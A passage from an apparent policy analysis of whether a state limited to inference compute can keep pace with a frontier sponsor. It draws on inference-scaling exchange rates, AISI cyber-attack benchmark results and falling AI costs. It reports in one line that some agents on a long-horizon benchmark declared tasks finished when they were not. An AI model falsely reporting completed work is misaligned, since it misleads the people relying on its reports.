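Two claims concern training deficits of much more than a year or two. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. Ansari claims that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a system that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ if the system compensates with repeated sampling, longer reasoning or several models together.

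Neither claim is based on a measurement. Ord uses his numbers to illustrate how a threshold on training compute could fail. Ansari gives no data and doesn't say how much inference is required. Under the formula, it would be between 100 and about 16,000 times more.

The rate in Ord's example is quite plausible. If 10,000 times more inference makes up for a thousandfold cut in training compute, *a* is 0.75, near the middle of his range. If the 14-fold figure from GPQA Diamond held for three successive tenfold cuts in training compute, about 3,000 times more inference would be enough.

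The rate may not hold that far. Ruiloba Portilla's figure covers a single factor of ten, and the plateaus in the data suggest an upper limit on what inference can add to a model with a given amount of training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected training compute to fall by a factor of a thousand or more only where answers are easy to check, and even there it would take at least 100,000 times more inference.

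Ord thinks getting past these plateaus takes substantial research and engineering, but that companies are making progress. His example is OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This is good evidence that some models can use very large compute budgets. It doesn't show that a small model can catch up with a large one, because o3 and o1-mini are separate models with different training.

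His claim is more plausible for a few important tasks, where someone might be willing to use 100,000 times the usual compute. For general use, that much compute would be too expensive.

### Making up for missing reinforcement learning

The rates so far apply to pre-training. Developers now also use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, which seems much easier to replace with inference. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference.

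Ord bases this mainly on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the gain from inference would take about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. Later models fit the pattern. By Ord's account, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

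At this rate, a recipient should be able to use ten times more inference to make up for the sponsor's model having had 100 times more reinforcement learning, if the models are otherwise the same. But the rate can't hold over the whole range, because it would imply that a model with almost no reinforcement learning could match one with 10,000 times as much by thinking 100 times longer. Ord's comparison of two Claude models also suggests that extra inference can't always replace reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning was what let the newer model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

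In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, the institute agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can solve at all. But it considers the data behind the 10,000-fold figure too thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. (A later version of the charts, which Ord reproduces, does confirm that each covers a hundredfold range.)

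Better training methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study in which one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another, though the study used far less compute than o1 did. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, and reinforcement learning would then be as hard to replace as inference. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently at first, when it was a small part of the cost of training.

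The dispute affects how easily a sponsor can extend its lead. Ord calculates that once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 seems to have reached that point in July 2025. By his estimate, a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. If the slope were twice as steep, it would take a thousand times more.

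Epoch AI also points out that extra inference cannot replace reinforcement learning for some tasks, including many of METR's, because the earlier model could not do them with any amount of inference. Ord and Epoch AI agree that the new abilities come largely from using longer outputs well, so the newly trained model also needs a lot of inference.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, questions how much of the recent progress came from extra inference. A longer task takes more tokens because there is more to do, just as it takes a person more hours. Redwood Research suspects that over 2025 new models mostly improved at a given cost relative to human labour, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If so, a recipient that keeps its old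 model falls behind at small budgets as well as large ones.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Formal proofs are easy to check, which makes mathematical research a good place to look for the limit on how much training inference can replace. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Villalobos and Atkinson expected inference to replace the most training under these conditions.

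Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. At their token prices, $300 would buy about twice as many tokens from Sol as from Astra.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. These attempts used more than $220,000 of compute, about eleven times the cost of the original run, and brought the total number of conjectures solved to five. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, once for $47, and two others in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved.

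Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI did not work under the $300 limit, so these successes can't be compared with Astra's two to measure progress at a fixed budget.

Adamczewski and Bloom did not give the older models larger budgets, so the benchmark shows a gap at equal spending but not what closing it would cost. One failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the two conjectures that Astra solved would fail on both a quarter of the time. But if all four older models had those odds and their results were independent, they would all fail on both only once in 256 runs.

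Smaller chances are much harder to rule out, because a single failed attempt can't distinguish a 5% chance of success from a one-in-a-million chance. If Sol has a 5% chance of solving one of these conjectures on a $300 attempt, a recipient could expect to spend about $6,000 to get a solution. If its chance is one in a million, the expected cost is $300 million.

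## If both sides get more inference, does the gap narrow or widen?

Exchange rates apply only while the newer model runs on its ordinary inference budget. An older model with a large budget can beat a newer model with a small one, yet the gap between them can still widen when both get the large budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

*More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allows both comparisons. AISI let AI agents (models that act through tools over many turns) run to large token budgets and recorded when each success came, rather than scoring each model once at a fixed limit. A success after 20 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 50 million, so a single long run gives a result for every smaller budget. The benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

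For cybersecurity, AISI used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent must break into a small test system and find a hidden piece of text. It converted the success rates into 80% time horizons. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
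| The frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Frontier's lead as a ratio | 3 | 3.5 |
| Frontier's lead in time | 1 hour 20 minutes | 10 hours |

When both models go from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the frontier's lead grows from 80 minutes to ten hours, and the ratio between their horizons rises slightly. If only the weaker model gets the increase, it reaches twice the frontier's horizon.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many tokens the weaker model would need to catch up. Increasing its token budget twentyfold multiplied its horizon by six. If that relationship held, the model would need about 16 million tokens to match the frontier's two-hour horizon, and about 400 million to match its 14-hour horizon. It may well plateau before then.

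The two rows come from separate charts, but they can fairly be compared because AISI used the same measure, kind of task and statistical fit for both. But the rise from 3 to 3.5 is too small to rely on, because AISI gives all four horizons as approximate. If the weaker model's true horizons were 35 minutes and 4.5 hours, the ratio would instead fall from 3.4 to 3.1.

The frontier figures are even less certain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) lists the suite's longest task at 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a two-hour frontier horizon at the same budget, unless two hours is a point on a fitted trend line or the model failed some shorter tasks. The suite can't measure further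 improvement once a model solves nearly every task, so the frontier's real lead at 50 million tokens may be larger than the table shows.

AISI also fitted a growth trend to the best models of the past year. The trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a difference in release dates produces a factor-of-3 gap at the smaller budget, it would therefore produce a gap of 3^1.6, or about 5.8, at the larger one. AISI's results are consistent with anything from a roughly constant ratio to one that nearly doubles. Across that whole range, the gap measured in hours widens.

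### Efficiency and reach

A newer model may do the same tasks with fewer tokens, or it may do tasks that the older model can hardly do at all. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure capability, explains that if each new model only reduced the compute needed for every task by the same factor, an older model could match any result by using that much more compute. METR sees some reason to think that newer models also reach scores that would have been almost impossible for earlier ones with any amount of compute.

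AISI's technical paper on its experiments, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), separates the two effects. It reports tests of three generations each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of them it received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. The paper also includes AISI's earlier data on cyber tasks, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, which brings the total to 12 models.

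On the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. A recipient could make up for that difference with four times as many tokens, but the newest models were also 49 percentage points more likely to solve a task of average difficulty at least twice, and the improvement was greater on harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the difference was 63 points, with no clear gain in efficiency, though the test had only 12 problems.

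These results apply only within the token limits, and an older model might complete some of the tasks it failed if it had a larger budget.

Long tasks help explain why a larger token budget can widen the gap. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, an old model and a new one may both run out before finishing a ten-hour task. With 50 million, the new model has enough to finish, but the old one may still fail because it went wrong much earlier.

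Until late 2025, this hardly mattered, because most agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes before they reached such limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the AI security company Irregular, recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10. Both a sponsor and a recipient could usually afford that for a task they cared about, so the fairer comparison for the peak gap gives both sides the large budget.

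The advantage of newer models varies by field. McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' order of release with their ranking by score at the largest token budget, and with their ranking by gain from each tenfold increase in tokens. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the orders match completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Newer models score higher at the largest budget | Newer models gain more per tenfold increase |
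|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Six models make 15 pairs, and a value of 0.60 means the newer model gained more in 12 of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model gained more in only 8 pairs, which is close to chance. Newer models score higher on that exam, but extra tokens help old and new models about equally, so the gap in points stays about the same as token budgets grow.

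Ruiloba Portilla found something similar in published test results. The best models' scores rose from one half-year to the next, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend. Most of that data comes from questions with short answers, such as competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. AISI's claim that newer models benefit disproportionately from more inference therefore has good support for cyber tasks and some for long tasks that use tools, but much less for answering questions.

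### A 32-step attack

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next, before it controls the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has known weaknesses and nobody defends it.

Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on it. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would mean 15.6 steps, which is close to the average of 16 in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6 thus gained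 about six steps when its budget increased tenfold.

Suppose GPT-4o gained one step from every tenfold increase in tokens. It would need about eight of them to close the 8.1-step difference, which would bring a single attempt to 10¹⁵ tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price per token, GPT-4o's attempt would cost about $850 million.

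The older model may gain even less than one step from a tenfold increase in tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in AISI's chart of the attack, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after a million tokens. If both models had ten times the tokens, the gap would grow from 8 steps to about 13.

The gap between neighbouring generations is much smaller. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, six more than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 gained about that many steps from its last tenfold increase in tokens. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, Opus 4.6 with a billion tokens would roughly match Mythos Preview with 100 million. Each attempt would cost about $850, which an attacker with one valuable target could easily afford.

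But the average number of steps makes the older model look closer than it is. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The same pattern appears in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in office software and other ordinary computer work. Extra inference mostly produced partial progress that all the strong agents could make with little compute, and Claude Opus was ahead of GPT-5.5 mainly because it finished more tasks.

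By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. A sponsor can evidently extend its lead between major releases by continuing to work on the same model.

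GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled and fell behind. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain such a long operation.

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. This was true at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task, so the larger budget didn't change the lag.

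### When the gap closes

A success rate can't go above 100%, so once the stronger model solves nearly every task on a test, extra inference can help only the weaker one. Suppose Arland's model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, Belmark's has a 1% chance, and a perfect verifier picks out any right answer.

| Attempts by each side | Arland succeeds | Belmark succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
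| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 56 points |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% | 37 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% | 0 points |

As both sides make more attempts, the gap first widens and then closes. If the task were harder, so that each side's chance of success per attempt were a hundred times smaller, this pattern would take about a hundred times as many attempts. A budget that closes the gap on today's tasks may therefore widen it on harder ones, where the sponsor is just beginning to succeed. If Belmark's chance per attempt were one in a million, a thousand attempts each would leave the gap at 99.9 points.

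*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the same pattern in general terms. Extra inference helps little when a model is too weak for the task, most at middling skill, and little again once the model solves most of the questions. Results from The Last Ones show both ends of this range. Of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' data, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

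A stronger model can also stop gaining from extra time well before it has solved everything. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents three hours on each of 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of them, 34 within the first hour. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, solved many of its tasks late. With a one-hour limit, it would have ranked 13th instead of eighth, and Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth. On this test, giving every model more time helped some weaker ones catch up.

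Time is a poor measure of inference compute, though. Hy4 needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a typical task, but each step took so long that it completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours. The extra time partly made up for slow service, which a recipient could fix with faster chips. Some fast agents also declared tasks finished when they were not, so the strongest models may have stopped too soon. A better scaffold might make them continue.

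Whether the gap closes also depends on the measure of success. In the example, Arland and Belmark both solve practically every task with 1,000 attempts each. But METR quotes Fogelson and colleagues, who argue that weaker and frontier models will diverge if success is measured by how many times the error rate falls by a factor of ten. Arland achieves about ten times as many of these tenfold reductions as Belmark at every budget, so the difference grows as both get more attempts. Small differences in error rate matter for long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 in a row only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for one that gets 99.9% right.

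Agents also reach a point where starting again is better than continuing. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on a chip. All four kept finding better solutions. At first they improved faster than they would have through independent attempts, but more slowly by the largest budgets. On a packing puzzle, three separate sessions gave better results than one long session or ten short ones using the same total tokens.

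If both sides use more inference to make fresh attempts, the gap can stay the same. Suppose one attempt by Arland is as good as the best of ten by Belmark. Arland's best of 100 is then as good as Belmark's best of 1,000. Belmark always needs ten times as many attempts to match Arland, and with equal budgets Arland has the better result ten times out of eleven, whether each side makes one attempt or a thousand. This fixed ratio no longer holds if Arland's model finds solutions that Belmark's never would.

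In AISI's data, older models tended to gain more than newer ones from splitting a fixed budget among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues split the budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The pattern held on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one long one. A recipient with an older model would often do better to make several shorter attempts, if it has a verifier to pick out the right answer.

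Newer models aren't always better, either. AISI reports in a footnote that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and has promised a paper on this. A recipient could avoid some of these losses by keeping several older models and using whichever is best for each task. But the sponsor usually has those models too, so this wouldn't give the recipient an advantage.

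In AISI's tests on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. Even at the largest budget, newer models scored hardly any better than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be a lack of medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or a grader that can't recognise better answers. If the result holds in practice, a health ministry with last year's model would lose little on questions like these, however much inference the sponsor used.

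## Do cheaper algorithms help a state that cannot train?

Every year, it takes less compute to get the same performance from AI. Part of this saving comes from software that works with any model, so a recipient can install it and get more work from its existing chips, even if the sponsor never sends new ones. The rest exists only in newly trained models, so a state that can't train has to wait for somebody to supply them.

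### What each saving requires

| Saving | How it works | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better serving software | Chips sit idle less and repeat less work | The software |
| Newer chips | More arithmetic per second and per dollar | New chips |
| Smaller models | A model with fewer weights matches an older, larger one | New weights |
| Shorter reasoning | A model reaches the answer in fewer tokens | New weights |
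| More efficient training | The same training compute produces a better model | Training compute, or new weights from someone who has it |

Serving software controls how a model runs on its chips. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. Caching stores the work done on text that many requests share. OpenAI used both for GPT-5.6, along with better load balancing and faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. Willison (2026) reports in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite many of the kernels. Combined with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, so the same chips could do 25% more work. A recipient could have its own model rewrite kernels too, without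 changing any weights.

Chips have improved steadily too. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness therefore grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year over nine years. A recipient benefits from this growth if its grant is a sum of money or includes newer replacement chips, but not if the grant is a fixed set of chips.

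Developers often make smaller models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. They can also train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Both methods change a model's weights, which requires training, so the recipient can use the resulting models but can't make them.

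### How fast costs have fallen

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In one of its examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score at low effort with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. A recipient still running o4-mini would not have got this saving.

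A later Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Emberson and Roodman, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. Emberson and Roodman find the cheapest model that reaches each score at each date, counting the cost of all the tokens it uses. This improves on Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a factor of 9 to 900 a year, which was based only on the price per token and so left out the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

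Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, compares the cost of answering about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could do it for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, could do it for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

Costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. On average they drop by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second a little under fivefold. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from companies giving up profit rather than from models using less compute. They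 did not test this explanation.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), an MIT analysis of prices from April 2024 to November 2025, also found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That figure covers models that offered the best value when they appeared, and the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two when all models were included. The rate also depended heavily on the level of performance. The price of scoring in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

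*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford price index, found a much slower fall. It estimated how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market, instead of following the cheapest model. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (range 10% to 59%). Without six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data, the estimate dropped to about 29%, and the data no longer ruled out that prices had stayed the same.

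Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell at constant quality. That result is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study.

The Epoch AI and MIT studies are more relevant to a recipient because they measure the cost per task. But both rely on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of a ministry's ordinary work has probably fallen more slowly than the studies suggest.

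### How much of the fall came with new models

Zhu also found that the per-token prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. The whole decline in the quality-adjusted price index came from better models going on sale, mostly in a few months of 2025 when models such as DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In the three months with the largest falls, the prices of models already on sale hardly moved the index. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

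This is the closest evidence on what a recipient would gain from keeping its original weights, but list prices are an imperfect guide to compute. A company whose costs fall can leave its price unchanged or cut it by more than its costs fell.

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a model it was already selling, by 80%. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, pointed out that Luna then matched the benchmark index score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. Luna had cost 2.5 times less than GPT-5.4 before the cut, and the cut accounts for the remaining factor of five. The kernel work explains only a 20% saving. OpenAI also made other improvements to its serving software, but it is unclear how much of the price cut they explain. The rest may have come out of OpenAI's profit margin, which would not help a state running models on its own chips.

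Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of profit margins and better chips from the fall in cost. They used open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After dividing by the improvement in chips, they attribute the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which builds on this estimate, gives the factor as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

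However, "algorithms" here covers distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only some of a model's weights for each token), as well as serving software. Gundlach and colleagues don't separate the gains a fixed model could get from those that required a new one. Taken with Zhu's results, their estimate suggests that new weights account for most of the threefold gain, though nobody has measured the share directly.

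It is also unclear whether smaller models or shorter reasoning contributed more. Epoch AI lists both but does not estimate how much of the saving came from each. In its FrontierMath example, shorter output accounted for the whole saving, since the price per token went up. Luna's launch price points toward smaller models, because Luna cost much less per token than the flagship it later matched.

### Two years on the same chips

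Suppose Belmark receives a fixed set of chips that can do 1,000 tasks a day. If it keeps its original weights, it gains only from improvements in serving software. If the sponsor also sends new weights that do the same tasks with less compute, Belmark gets the full threefold improvement each year. The 25% annual gain from serving software alone in the table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's kernel saving recurs every year.

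| Tasks per day | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,560 |
| Refreshed weights | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The 25% figure is a guess based on one company's work on one generation of models. If better software doubled output each year, Belmark would reach 4,000 tasks a day with its original weights, less than half of what it could do with new weights. The estimate for new weights is also uncertain, and the interval in *Efficiency vs Capability* would put it between about 2,400 and 46,000 tasks a day.

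A 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost is the wrong rate to use for Belmark, because it includes the effects of newer chips and thinner profit margins, and Belmark gets neither. Using it would wrongly imply 25,000 to 100,000 tasks a day after two years.

Arland benefits from the same improvements. If it starts at 10,000 tasks a day and adds no chips, new weights raise its output to 90,000. If Belmark gets the same new weights, it still produces a tenth as much as Arland, but the difference grows from 9,000 tasks a day to 81,000. If Belmark keeps its original weights, its output falls to less than a fiftieth of Arland's.

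Belmark could instead keep doing 1,000 tasks a day and use the compute it saves to work longer on each one. After two years of refreshed weights, it could use nine times as much inference per task. By Ord's exchange rate, that is equivalent to 3 to 9 times as much training compute. Arland's training compute would grow 25-fold over those two years if it kept increasing fivefold a year. Needing less inference to reach the old level of capability would therefore make up for only part of Arland's progress, even if Arland did not use the same savings to let its own model think longer.

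By controlling new weights, the sponsor thus has considerable control over how useful its chips are to recipients. It could send each new model a year late, or send none. But recipients could also use open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by some months.

### A recipient that can train a little

An agreement might allow training runs below a certain size. The recipient would then gain directly from more efficient training, because each permitted run would produce a better model than the last.

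Estimates of this improvement vary widely. Studies of how well models predict text give about 3 times a year, and an estimate based on a broad range of benchmarks gives about 6. Estimates based on how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones range from 16 to 60.

Suppose an agreement limits Belmark to training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows what such a run could do at each rate.

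| Yearly gain in training efficiency | After two years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth | Time to match a model that took 20 times the limit at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 9 months |

To keep the permitted models from improving, the limit would have to fall within two years to a ninth of its original level at the lowest rate, and to 1/3,600 of it at the highest. The larger reduction would rule out almost any useful training.

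The higher rates probably include some help from existing models. A developer catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy published methods and use better data than the original developer had. The catch-up estimates also leave out many closed models, because their training compute is unknown. These estimates therefore don't show that a state working alone could improve 16-fold or 60-fold a year. A recipient of inference compute could use the model on its new chips to produce training data, so the faster rates are more plausible for Belmark than for a state with the same training limit and no strong model to learn from.

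### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training doesn't necessarily close a capability gap. Under the "access effect", more people can afford to train a model to a given level. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, took 97.7% less compute than in 2012. Under the "performance effect", everyone can also train a better model for the same money. In the paper's example of three actors with different budgets, those with less money eventually reach what the largest investor could do earlier, but by then the largest investor has new capabilities.

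The argument concerns states and companies that train models. A recipient with no training compute gains nothing directly from more efficient training. It gains access to old capabilities only when someone else trains a model with the better methods and shares the weights, while the sponsor gets the performance effect immediately.

The same two effects appear in inference costs. While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. With spending held constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast, though higher spending mattered much less in competition maths and software engineering. A recipient with a fixed set of chips can therefore use last year's capabilities more and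 more widely, while the newest models become harder for it to run.

Rising costs need not hold the sponsor back, because the best models can also do longer and more valuable tasks. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks at the limit of their ability (those they complete half the time), and that this ratio has not risen as the models improved.

Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument is stronger if new methods save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If a method saves the same proportion at every scale, a sponsor with 100 times the recipient's training compute still has a hundredfold advantage after both adopt it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, tested whether savings grow with scale by training small language models with older and newer methods and comparing how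 much compute each method needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text.

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. A large developer that switched to transformers would thus have gained nearly four times as much as a small one. But other improvements, including a better method for adjusting weights and the changes between early and modern transformers, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

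These were small experiments, and the transformer dates from 2017. They show that a major new design can widen the gap between large and small developers, but most improvements since then may not have. A recipient with a small training allowance could keep its relative position if future progress comes mainly from refinements to transformers and it learns the methods. It could fall behind after another change of design, even with full access to the research.

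Mixture-of-experts models may also favour scale. Among the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues compared, these designs offered the best value at higher levels of accuracy, while models that use all their weights for every token were better value at the lowest levels. They suspect that each "expert" within a model has to be a certain size to be useful. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have been better trained in other ways.

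Epoch AI thinks models probably also need a minimum size to do general agentic work, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models already seem more brittle. A recipient's costs may therefore stop falling sooner on long, varied tasks than on benchmarks, even if it keeps receiving new weights.

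## Which models would the recipients run?

A recipient needs model weights to run on its chips, and a state that can't train models has to get them from someone else. Its lag behind the sponsor therefore depends mostly on the age of the best weights it can get, though longer runs and better scaffolds can partly make up for older weights.

A recipient could get weights from the sponsor, download them from developers who publish them, or train a model of its own on chips outside the grant. It could also steal weights, which would give it a current model at once but very probably break the agreement. It will run the best model it has, which limits the sponsor's control. If Arland sends each new model to Belmark twelve months late while open-weight models trail Arland's by six months, Belmark will run the open-weight models and Arland's delay will have no effect.

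### Where weights come from

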